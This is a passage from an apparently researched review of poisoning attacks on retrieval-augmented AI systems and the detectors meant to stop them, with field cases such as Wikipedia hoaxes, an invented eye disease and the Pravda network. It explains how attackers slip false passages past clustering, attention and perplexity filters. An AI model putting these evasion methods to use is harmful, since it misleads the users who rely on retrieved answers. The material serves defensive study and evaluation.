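With two planted passages, CoordGuard lowered the attack success rate to about the rate at which the model gives the attacker's answer without any planted passages. With one, the attack success rate was three times as high, though still less than half of what it was without a defence. A lone planted passage must sometimes join a group, although Li and colleagues say it joins none, because otherwise removing a group would hardly have lowered the rate. It probably often links to genuine passages on the same subject and is removed with them. When it doesn't, CoordGuard may remove genuine passages and leave the false one.

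An attacker who needs only one document can therefore avoid much of the risk. MIRAGE and CorruptRAG each plant one text, and KEPo plants one per target. KEPo's text is also well connected to true facts, so in principle it could evade both detectors that look for isolated claims and detectors that look for clusters. GRAGPoison's three versions of each false relationship would be easier to find. But Li and colleagues tested CoordGuard only on plain retrieval, so it is not yet known how well its idea works on the material that a graph-based system retrieves.

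### Why honest documents also cluster

Several honest articles about one event mention the same people, dates and places, so their vectors are close together and close to the question. If one news agency reports that Quantum Systems bought NeoChip and ten websites rewrite the report, the articles look much like coordinated poisoning. Removing duplicates first would not solve this. Li and colleagues found that near-duplicates were the cause in only 1% of the clean NQ questions on which CoordGuard lowered accuracy. In 80% of those questions, all the evidence for the answer came from a single source, and CoordGuard removed the group formed by that source's passages.

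The loss of accuracy was much smaller on HotpotQA, where always filtering lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 points and cut the ASR from 73.5% to 30.9%. The genuine passages for its multi-step questions are probably less alike. An operator can't assume that the loss measured on one collection will be the same on another.

*CleanBase*, by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), scans the whole knowledge base before anyone asks a question. According to Li and colleagues, it looks for groups of documents with very similar meanings. This could find planted documents before they do any harm, as well as groups that would never appear together in one set of search results. But the scan can't use a question to identify which groups matter, and a mistake is more serious, because removing a group of honest documents affects every question about that subject. Large knowledge bases are also harder to scan.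 The NQ collection of about 2.7 million texts has some 3.6 trillion pairs, so in practice a scan can compare each text only with its nearest neighbours.

### Varied wording and attackers who know the detector

The simplest way to catch copies is to discard any passage whose similarity to another is above a fixed limit. In the NeoChip example, a limit of 0.95 would let all three planted passages through. Li and colleagues cite *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, in which Lee and Kim (2026) show that planted texts with varied wording can get past such filters and still jointly mislead the model. (In a Sybil attack, a single attacker poses as many sources.) In Li and colleagues' own tests, removing duplicates also barely lowered the ASR.

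CoordGuard holds up better because it compares each pair of passages with the other pairs in the same set instead of using a fixed threshold, and embeddings reflect meaning more than wording. Paraphrasing the planted passages made them easier to detect, and the attack success rate was 12.0% when filtering was always applied.

Li and colleagues also had the planted passages support the same false answer with incompatible invented evidence. This raised the attack success rate against an undefended system from 55.8% to 67.8%, but under CoordGuard the rate stayed at about 15%. Groups formed about as often even when each planted passage gave a different wrong answer. CoordGuard therefore seems to respond mainly to how closely passages stick to the subject of the question, and much less to whether they agree. This fits how much it worsens results on clean questions, where the passages closest to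 the subject often contain the answer.

Other attackers did somewhat better:

- Passages written with less coordination lowered the AUC to 0.690 and had an ASR of 29.0% under CoordGuard, compared with 55.0% without it.
- An attacker who wrote several candidates and chose those with low CoordGuard scores raised the ASR under always filtering from 18.0% to 21.9%. With the gate at its strictest setting, which acts on 5% of clean questions, this attacker did far better. CoordGuard then acted on only 13% of attacked questions instead of 33%, and the ASR reached 50.5%.
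- An attacker who also chose candidates for their power to mislead the model raised the ASR without a defence from 59% to 74%, but only from 16.6% to 22.5% under always filtering.
- With five planted passages for five places, the ASR under CoordGuard was 38.3%, since there may be no genuine passages left to keep.

All of these attackers had to keep their passages close enough to the question for the retriever to find them, which limits how far they can lower the score. But they mostly chose among passages that were already written. Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who repeatedly rewrites passages against the complete defended system, as MIRAGE does against its stand-in models. They also tested no answering model with more than 9 billion parameters.

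## Comparisons across detectors and the cost of false alarms

The detection results so far come from separate experiments, so their figures cannot be ranked against one another. Conditions matter so much that PoisonedRAG's attack success rate (ASR) on Natural Questions (NQ) with no defence in place ranges from 5% to 97% across four studies.

Two of these studies also test several defences under the same conditions. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks against seven defences. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, compared a new filter with several older defences. (Baolei Zhang led both the benchmark and the CorruptRAG study.)

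| Study | Planted texts | Passages retrieved | Answering model | ASR of PoisonedRAG on NQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | 5 | PaLM 2 | 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues, benchmark | 5 | 5 | GPT-4o-mini | 62% |
| Zhang and colleagues, CorruptRAG study | 1 | 5 | Four OpenAI models | 52–69% |
| Choudhary and colleagues, Wikipedia passages | 1 | 10 | Three models | 35–50% |
| Choudhary and colleagues, Google results | 1 | 10 | Five models | 5–11% |

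The studies also define attack success differently. Zou et al. and Choudhary et al. count any reply that contains the attacker's answer as a success, while the benchmark uses GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the reply matches that answer.

Readers can easily overlook which model wrote the false passages and which source was searched. The benchmark's 62% rose to 84% when GPT-4.1 wrote the false passages instead of GPT-4o-mini, with the same answering model. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 35% of the time with Wikipedia passages and 5% with Google results, perhaps because the Google results contained more support for the true answer.

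An attack success rate (ASR) of 10% with a detector in place is a large improvement if the attack would have succeeded 90% of the time without it, but only a slight one if it would have succeeded 12% of the time.

### Seven defences against the same attacks

The benchmark uses 100 target questions for each attack type on each question set. The table shows its NQ results for PoisonedRAG and the rewritten version of CorruptRAG. Without an attack, the system answered 82% of these questions correctly.

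| Defence | PoisonedRAG: ASR | PoisonedRAG: accuracy | CorruptRAG: ASR | CorruptRAG: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 27% | 88% | 4% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 25% | 83% | 4% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
| Filter on the length of embedding vectors | 61% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
| InstructRAG, which makes the model explain its use of the passages | 57% | 39% | 62% | 37% |
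| Astute RAG | 58% | 39% | 69% | 23% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 43% | 26% | 46% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 4% | 70% |

The perplexity filter made almost no difference. It used Llama 2, a real language model, so this result avoids the tokeniser problem in the GRAGPoison and ADMIT tests. Some of the benchmark's other detection figures contradict each other, so the attack success rates are a safer guide. For example, the filter reportedly produced no false positives or false negatives against the AGGD attack on NQ, yet its overall accuracy was 46% and the attack success rate barely changed.

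TrustRAG looks far better than the rest, but much of its accuracy probably comes from the model's built-in knowledge. PoisonedRAG's texts filled nearly all five retrieval slots, and TrustRAG removed nearly all of those texts, so the model had few passages left. TrustRAG's second stage then prompts the model to use its own knowledge as well as any remaining passages.

If so, GPT-4o-mini could already answer roughly two-thirds of the questions correctly without retrieval. Astute RAG, which also draws on built-in knowledge, still gave the attacker's answer to more than half. A model can therefore miss a question it would otherwise get right when the retrieved passages all contradict the correct answer.

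### How TrustRAG's false alarms disappeared from view

TrustRAG's published false positive rate against PoisonedRAG is between 0% and 12% on the five standard question sets. These low figures are misleading because hardly any of the retrieved passages were genuine. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, only about 5% were. TrustRAG misclassified about 5% of all the passages in that set and missed almost no planted ones, so it must have removed most of the genuine ones. The published rate of 12% is probably an average over questions, with a question that has no genuine passages counted as having no false alarms.

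Tests with an attack called Phantom give a better estimate of false alarms. Its texts did not reach the top five retrieved passages, so all five were genuine, and TrustRAG removed between 26% and 50% of them.

Zhang and colleagues also expanded each collection with 5 or 30 texts per target question, all supporting the correct answer. With five added per question, TrustRAG's false positive rate against PoisonedRAG rose to between 89% and 97%. Its clustering stage often discarded all five retrieved passages, even when all were genuine.

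With 30 documents added on HotpotQA, the TrustRAG defence did more harm than the PoisonedRAG attack. Without a defence, the system under attack answered 88% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 5%. With TrustRAG, it answered 59% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 9%.

The extra texts were themselves a good defence. On NQ, PoisonedRAG's ASR fell from 62% to 11% with five added and to 3% with 30. The ASR of CorruptRAG's rewritten version fell from 88% to 50% with five and to 20% with 30. These results show the value of abundant correct evidence, but the method would be hard to use in practice. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts to support known answers, and each opened with the target question, but an operator rarely knows which questions an attacker will choose.

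### A filter that measures attention

Choudhary and colleagues start from the idea that one false passage can override nine genuine ones only by having an unusual influence on the answer. They estimate this influence from attention weights, which a language model uses to decide how much each earlier token contributes as it writes the next one. Their attention-variance filter, or AV Filter, adds up the attention that the answer gives to each passage and divides by the total for all passages:

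share of passage i = attention to passage i / attention to all retrieved passages

The filter removes the passage with the largest share of attention when the variance of the shares exceeds 26.2, a threshold that the researchers set using clean questions about the news. If ten passages each have a 10% share, the variance is 0. If one has 37% and the other nine have 7% each, it is 81. When nine passages have equal shares, the tenth needs about a quarter of the attention to cross the threshold. After each removal the filter recalculates the variance, up to a limit on the number of removals, which was one when one passage in ten was planted.

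The table averages the published results for PoisonedRAG over three models (Mistral-7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4o) and three question sets, with Google results as the source.

| Defence | ASR |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9% |
| Warning the model about misleading passages | 18.3% |
| Removing the passage with the highest perplexity | 20.1% |
| Removing the passage that a separate model ranks as most relevant | 7.1% |
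| AV Filter | 6.8% |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 3.8% |

Removing the passage with the highest perplexity was slightly worse than doing nothing, presumably because it often discarded genuine evidence. Removing the most relevant passage worked almost as well as the AV Filter, since a planted passage answers the question so directly. But it also removes what may be the best evidence for every question with no planted passage.

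RobustRAG let through fewer attacks than the AV Filter but lowered accuracy more. Without an attack, average accuracy over the same nine combinations was 67.9% with no defence, 62.4% with the AV Filter and 57.8% with RobustRAG. An operator who considers a wrong answer worse than a missing one might still prefer RobustRAG.

### Where the attention signal weakens

With the AV Filter in place, attacks on Natural Questions succeeded about 5% of the time on average when the passages came from Google results, and about 15% when they came from Wikipedia. CorruptRAG was sometimes harder to stop than PoisonedRAG. On short-answer news questions with Llama 2, one version of the filter lowered CorruptRAG's success rate only from 63% to 39%.

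The filter also relies on at least two genuine passages supporting the correct answer. If only one does, it may attract most of the attention, and the filter may remove it. In the benchmark, most NQ questions had only one correct passage among the top five, so this could happen often in an ordinary collection.

Choudhary and colleagues also tested attackers who rewrote a planted passage to spread the attention more evenly. These attacks succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most. Each setting had only 20 questions, so 35% is seven successes. The attackers needed access to the model and to the exact genuine passages, and the slowest setting took about five hours of computation per question.

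The newer attack in *InceptionRAG* (2026) splits the deception between two passages that are harmless separately but mislead a model when it reasons from both. On NQ, it succeeded 72.3% of the time against an attention-based defence, compared with at most 16.7% for earlier attacks. Larger models, which usually reason better, were more vulnerable to it. The AV Filter's good results therefore apply to attacks that put the whole false answer in one conspicuous place.

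### Reading the model's internal activations

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, judge the answer instead of the documents. They use the model's activations, the numbers that its layers calculate as it processes a prompt. RevPRAG works in three steps:

1. It records the activations for the last token of the prompt at every layer.
2. A neural network turns them into a short vector. Training moves the vectors of correct answers close together and separates them from those of poisoned answers.
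3. The detector compares a new answer's vector with labelled examples, 100 by default, and gives it the label of the nearest one.

RevPRAG's headline result is a true positive rate of about 98% and a false positive rate of about 1%. Across five models and three question sets, the true positive rate stayed between 97.0% and 99.9%, but the false positive rate ranged from 0.1% to 7.0%. On HotpotQA, RevPRAG also worked when only one of the five retrieved passages came from the attacker.

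The test is easier than it sounds because every "correct" example combines accurate retrieved text with a correct answer, and every "poisoned" one combines planted text with the attacker's answer. RevPRAG could therefore score well by recognising planted passages in the prompt, without detecting that the answer is false. On HotpotQA, a text classifier applied to the retrieved content came close, with a true positive rate of 95.6% (RevPRAG: 97.3%) and a false positive rate of 1.8% (RevPRAG: 1.7%). A test would be more informative if it included wrong answers given without planted text and correct answers given despite it.

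The method also requires labelled examples of poisoning and access to the model's internals. An operator who uses a closed model through an outside service could not run it, although the service's owner could.

### False alarms when poisoned documents are rare

Even rates like RevPRAG's leave a problem when poisoned documents are rare. Let π be the share of documents that are poisoned, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

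πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a knowledge base of one million documents contains 50 false ones.

| Detector | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Correct flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 60% | 40 | about 600,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Catches 98%, wrongly flags 1% | 49 | about 10,000 | 1 in 205 |

The first detector has the rates of the perplexity filter on GRAGPoison text written by Llama. The second has RevPRAG's headline rates, although RevPRAG evaluates answers and could not scan a store of documents. If a person needed two minutes to check each flag, the checks would take about 20,000 hours for the first detector and about 335 for the second. Deleting everything flagged would avoid that work, but with the first detector it would remove 60% of the knowledge base.

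The second detector's false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 20,000 for half of its flags to be correct. Most published tests are too small to establish a rate that low. ADMIT's perplexity test used 900 clean passages per dataset. Even a detector that made no false alarms on 900 passages could plausibly have an actual false positive rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 false flags in a million documents.

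### Scanning the store or checking each question

Poisoned documents make up a much larger share of what a system retrieves for a targeted question. If one of ten retrieved passages is poisoned, the weaker detector flags on average 0.8 poisoned passages and 5.4 clean ones, so about 13% of its flags are correct. The stronger detector flags 0.98 poisoned passages and 0.09 clean ones, so about 92% are correct.

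These percentages apply only to questions under attack, and the operator doesn't know which those are. If one question in 1,000 is under attack, one in every 10,000 retrieved passages is poisoned. The stronger detector would then flag about 100 clean passages for each poisoned one, so only 1% of its flags would be correct.

A false alarm does less damage at this stage, however, because the system loses a passage for only one question. The document stays in the store, and nobody has to review it. The AV Filter removed a passage from 24% of clean sets on average, but it could remove only one passage from each set of ten, so it discarded 2.4% of the clean passages. TrustRAG's 26% to 50% counts individual passages, so it isn't comparable with the AV Filter's 24%.

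A scan of the store can also stop a document before anyone reads an answer based on it. The scan runs once per document, which leaves time for slower checks of the source, while a check at question time adds work to every answer. For example, the AV Filter needs an answer before it can measure attention, and RobustRAG runs the model separately on each passage. An operator could also combine the two checks by reviewing only the documents that the question-time filter flags repeatedly.

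### What perfect labels achieved

A detector's catch rate also doesn't measure how well the system will use its warnings. Liang and colleagues gave GraphRAG source-trust scores that were the equivalent of a detector that catches every planted text and raises no false alarms, but GRAGPoison's attack success rate on MuSiQue fell only from 89.2% to 45.7%.

The planted texts stayed in the system, and the model had to decide how much a score of 3 out of 5 should count against them. Removing the texts would have left only the mistakes that GraphRAG makes without them. Labelling documents with scores instead of removing them does less harm when the detector is wrong, since a genuine document with a low score can still contribute to the answer, but it gives weaker protection against the planted texts that the detector catches.

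### Whether detectors fail on the same documents

Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of poisoned documents, and a document is flagged if either detector flags it. Only 4% of poisoned documents escape if the detectors' errors are independent, but 20% still escape if both miss the same ones. This rule also increases false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of clean documents and those errors are independent, the two together flag almost 10%. Requiring both to agree would cut false alarms to 0.25%, but would also lower the detection rate from 80% for a single detector to 64%.

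Choudhary and colleagues tested a combination by running the AV Filter first and then RobustRAG's keyword version on the remaining passages. These are the averages over 18 settings, made up of three models, three question sets and two attacks:

| Defence | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 56.3% | 7.5% |
| AV Filter | 60.9% | 5.9% |
| Both | 58.7% | 1.2% |

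The combination let through fewer attacks than either method alone, but its accuracy was slightly below the AV Filter's. The gain over RobustRAG may be smaller than it looks, because RobustRAG's average ASR for these settings is about 4% in the same paper's main results. The paper does not explain why the figures differ.

If the two methods failed independently on attacks that succeed without a defence, the ASR under each alone would imply a combined ASR of about 1.8%. The observed 1.2% is close, but it is weak evidence of independence because each setting had only 100 questions and the AV Filter changes which passages RobustRAG receives. A direct test would measure how often the second method catches attacks that the first misses. There appears to be no published measurement of this for detectors of plausible false documents.

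Some of these checks probably fail on the same attacks. A single fluent document like MIRAGE's could pass both of RAGuard's checks. The AV Filter and RobustRAG both rely on genuine passages outnumbering planted ones, as they did throughout the combination test. If three of five retrieved passages support the same false answer, attention is spread over several planted passages and the false answer also has the highest keyword count, so both methods are likely to fail on that question.

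## Evidence from human readers and public knowledge sources

An operator who asks staff to check flagged documents relies on them to recognise false ones. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) tested how well readers do this, using documents from a new attack. The attack starts with the genuine passage that ranks highest for the target question. An algorithm changes a few words at a time to keep the passage close to the question, rejecting any version with a perplexity above 50 under GPT-2, a small and old language model. Another model then adds a sentence that states the false answer in the passage's style.

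Ten people with research experience in language processing rated 600 documents, 150 of each kind, on several scales from 1 to 5. Qian counted a document as flagged if its combined rating for suspiciousness was at least 4. The perplexities in the table are averages from Qian's main experiment on Natural Questions (NQ).

| Documents | Perplexity | Fluency | Suspiciousness | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
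| Genuine | 28.4 | 4.52 | 1.42 | 7.3% |
| SilentRetrieval | 32.4 | 4.03 | 1.94 | 14.7% |
| PoisonedRAG | 412.6 | 2.83 | 3.58 | 56.7% |
| An older attack that chooses words only for retrieval | 847.2 | 1.87 | 4.24 | 83.3% |

The readers flagged 22 of the 150 SilentRetrieval documents and 11 of the 150 genuine ones. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.064), but Qian warns that the study does not prove that the planted documents are indistinguishable from genuine ones. The readers also rated the planted documents worse on every scale, so a larger study might well find a clear difference.

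Even if the gap is real, flagging planted documents twice as often as genuine ones would not help an operator much. If one document in 1,000 is planted, only about one in 500 flagged documents would be planted.

A perplexity filter with a threshold of 50 caught 8.7% of the SilentRetrieval documents. It would wrongly flag slightly fewer than 5% of genuine NQ passages, so it was roughly twice as likely to flag a planted document as a genuine one. The attack aimed to stay below this threshold, so the filter might do better against an attacker who did not know it.

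The 56.7% for PoisonedRAG probably reflects garbled wording more than false content. A perplexity above 400 suggests that Qian used the version in which an algorithm chooses the opening words. Readers might flag far fewer passages that open with a plain question, and even fewer that contain no question.

Qian asked the readers whether a passage looked factual, not whether its claim was true. A reviewer who knew the subject or used a search engine could do better.

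### How long hoaxes last on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors can look things up when they review articles that people wrote to deceive them. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 articles that English Wikipedia editors had flagged as hoaxes and deleted after discussion. Nearly all were about people, events or things that never existed.

Trusted Wikipedia editors check each new article, usually within an hour of its creation. They flagged 90% of known hoaxes during this check or within an hour of it. About 1% lasted more than a year, and a hoax that survived its first day had an 18% chance of surviving at least another year. An article about an invented "Bicholim conflict" held "good article" status for about five years. These figures exclude undiscovered hoaxes, so they may understate how long hoaxes last.

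Most hoaxes had few readers. Among those that lasted at least a week, the median was three views a day, though 1% had 100 or more.

### What the links around a hoax reveal

Kumar and colleagues compared 301 successful Wikipedia hoaxes with legitimate articles created on the same days. They counted a hoax as successful if it had lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. The hoaxes had a median of 11 links to other Wikipedia articles, compared with 12 for legitimate articles, but the two groups differed in how the linked articles connected to one another.

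To measure this, take the n articles that a page links to, leave out the page itself, and count the pairs with a link between them. If there are E such pairs, the clustering coefficient is

C = 2E / (n(n − 1))

which is the share of all possible pairs that are linked. Suppose an article about NeoChip links to Quantum Systems, a chip factory, a stock exchange and a city. Four articles make six pairs, and if three of those pairs are linked, C is 0.5. A hoax about an imaginary firm might link to four real articles that have little to do with one another. If only one pair is linked, C is about 0.17.

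Legitimate articles tended to have higher clustering coefficients than successful hoaxes with similar numbers of links. The subjects related to a real subject usually already refer to one another, and a hoaxer who adds links to make a page look convincing may not reproduce that pattern.

The history of an article's title also differed. Wikipedia often mentions a real subject long before anybody writes an article about it.

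| | Legitimate articles | Successful hoaxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another article mentioned the title before the page existed | 60% | 40% |
| Of these, first mention over a year earlier | 75% | 35% |
| Of these, first mention less than an hour earlier | under 5% | 24% |
| Creator had registered within the previous hour | about 3% | 25% |

Kumar and colleagues suspect that hoaxers themselves planted many of the earlier mentions that came from users who had not logged in. Such users added 45% of the first mentions of hoaxes, compared with 19% for legitimate articles.

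### People against the classifier

The researchers trained a classifier on each article's appearance, its link network, earlier mentions of its title and its creator's editing history. On a test set in which half the articles were hoaxes, the classifier was right 92% of the time and had an AUC of 0.98. The clustering coefficient alone did as well as the creator's editing history, and no other group of features did better.

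They then gave online workers 320 pairs of articles, each with one successful hoax and one legitimate article, and asked which was the hoax. The workers could not search the web or follow links. The two sets of articles had similar lengths, formatting and numbers of links.

| Judge | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| People | 66% |
| Classifier with all features | 86% |
| Classifier with appearance features only | 47% |
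| Guessing | 50% |

People tended to suspect shorter articles with fewer links, although the hoaxes were usually the longer ones. The hardest hoaxes to recognise were about 2.7 times as long as the easiest.

This is the main field evidence that linkage can expose a credible false article, and it is fairly strong because the hoaxers were trying to fool Wikipedia rather than a detector in an experiment. The classifier also found hoaxes that editors had missed, including a nearly seven-year-old article about an invented popcorn entrepreneur. But the 86% does not come from linkage alone, because the classifier also used the creator's history, which many knowledge bases do not record. The comparison does not include a classifier that used only link features.

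The result also applies mainly to articles about subjects that do not exist. Kumar and colleagues left out false statements in otherwise accurate articles, because Wikipedia has no way to tag them individually. If an attacker changes the former owner in a genuine article about NeoChip, the article keeps its links, its earlier mentions and its original creator. Most of the laboratory attacks make false claims about real people, firms and diseases, so detection based on these features might miss them.

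Attackers who knew about the features could also fake some of them. Copying the links from a real article about a similar company would reproduce that article's clustering coefficient. A mention more than a year old is harder to fake, since the attacker has to plant it and wait.

Later work only partly tests these findings. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) reports that hoaxes differ from legitimate articles in appearance but not strongly in their number of hyperlinks. This agrees with the medians of 11 and 12, but counting links does not test whether the linked articles form a coherent group. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) provides a dataset of hoax articles and attributes slow progress on detection to the earlier lack of one.

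No published study appears to have tested the link features on machine-written hoaxes. A language model could easily add the formatting and links that many failed hoaxes lacked, and might choose a more coherent set of links than a hurried hoaxer would.

### A disease that does not exist

Wikipedia's hoaxes reached human readers directly. Several well-documented cases show that chatbots have also repeated planted falsehoods to users outside the laboratory. These cases can't show how often this happens, because people rarely publish an account of a false page that no chatbot repeated. They also don't show how well a detector would have worked, because nobody reports having run one on the planted pages.

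In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition that they blamed on blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts about it on Medium and two papers on a preprint server. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "intriguing and relatively rare", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light. ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

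In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that when she described only the symptoms, the language models she tried first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, the invented disease, after she had ruled these out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

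The papers were much easier to expose than a typical plausible false document. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper states that it is entirely made up. A system that retrieved only a short passage might have missed these signs, but one that had the whole paper could have rejected it without any medical knowledge.

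According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India also missed the clues and cited the preprints as genuine in a paper in *Cureus*, which the journal later retracted. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, though she gives no measurements. Even if it did not, the citation would be a problem for linkage detectors, because it connected the false claim to the medical literature through an honest paper in a peer-reviewed journal.

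Neither account establishes whether the chatbots' answers came from training or retrieval. Osmanovic Thunström designed the test with training in mind and expected the pages to enter Common Crawl, a large archive of web text that AI developers use. She also notes that chatbots take in current information from the internet. Live search probably explains at least some of the answers, because they appeared within a few months, and that would be quick for training and releasing a new model.

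### A contest that never took place

Retrieval is a much clearer explanation for the results of a test by Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC. In 2026, he published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, citing a made-up contest in South Dakota and putting himself first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, which is hardly enough time for a developer to train and release a new model.

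Germain planted a second article about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for the subject, Google's AI summary described two of his invented officers and their tricks.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then wrote about a later contest in Paris and put herself first, but the system she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. Germain suggests that his own claim had more support by then, from his original page, several blog posts and a BBC article that repeated the claim while explaining that it was false. If he is right, an article debunking a false claim can help keep it in a chatbot's answers. But this is one failed attempt, and nobody tested his explanation.

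Germain also mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, it cited a page on which a company ranked itself first. Such pages are biased but not necessarily false, so the figure does not measure how often chatbots repeat planted falsehoods.

### The Pravda network and two very different rates

Audits that ask chatbots a fixed set of questions can measure how often they repeat false claims. Two groups did this for Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that publish only material collected from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

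NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from a Moscow-based news network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, report that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. The audit covered 15 false stories, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, in The Decoder, reports that 33.5% of replies repeated the claim, 48.2% identified it as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive.

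Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. In April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 replies, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions and its scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting replies that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it. The Decoder's breakdown does put those replies in separate categories, but outsiders can't check how NewsGuard assigned them. The lower figure comes from 416 replies to just 13 questions, each asked 32 times, so a different 13 could easily have given a different rate. Neither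 figure measures how often ordinary users see such claims, since both groups chose questions about known falsehoods.

A chatbot that repeats a claim found on a Pravda site may have got it elsewhere. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 replies that supported a false claim, but almost all the references to Pravda came from Copilot. Only four replies used a Pravda page as support. In the other cases, the claim may have come from another website, from training data or from what the question implied. When a reply linked to a Pravda page, the chatbot had presumably found it through web search. Another 30 replies cited Pravda without using it as support, and about a third of these presented its claim as one side of conflicting reports.

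Results may also have changed since. In an informal test in November 2025, reported on the website of the Australian university UTS (2025), ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's false claims and linked to fact-checkers, but the test was too small to show a trend.

### When nothing competes with the false page

The type of question made a clear difference in the Alyukov audit:

| Questions | Replies | Replies referring to Pravda |
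| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 about broad claims that major outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| 5 from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| 5 about details found only in Pravda's stories | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. When a user asks about such a topic, the search finds few reliable sources to return. They consider data voids a better explanation than "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web with falsehoods to influence chatbots.

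The two explanations are compatible, since an attacker can look for a void and fill it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create a void on purpose, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states already target such voids. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues that both audits support the broader point that propaganda does best on obscure subjects.

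The other two cases probably also succeeded largely because no other pages competed with the planted ones. There were presumably no pages about bixonimania before Osmanovic Thunström's team invented the word, and Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed virtually no search interest in hot-dog-eating journalists. A planted page on such a subject can rank first without any optimisation, and no passage retrieved with it gives a different answer. These successes therefore reveal little about how the same chatbots would handle a false page about a well-covered subject.

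Copies of a false story may also fill a data void. Lawfare describes false stories that spread across fringe sites until AI systems pick them up and summarise them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had been citing Pravda sites, which gives the network links from pages that a detector might trust. Similarity-based detectors could find some of the copies, but they would miss a single page like Germain's, which has no copies.

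Voids also leave fact-conflict detectors with nothing to compare. If every retrieved passage comes from the planted page, ReliabilityRAG will find no contradictions, and the model has no built-in knowledge of a newly invented disease. A curated medical database would lack bixonimania, but it would lack a genuinely new condition too, so absence can't distinguish the two. Checking for earlier mentions has the same problem, since 40% of the legitimate Wikipedia articles had no earlier mentions.

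The system could still tell the user how little evidence there is. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines show a warning when a query falls into a data void and pass it on to the chatbots that use them. They could do this without judging whether the page is true. The warning would also appear on honest reports of new events, but it would usually be accurate there because those reports also start with only one or two sources.
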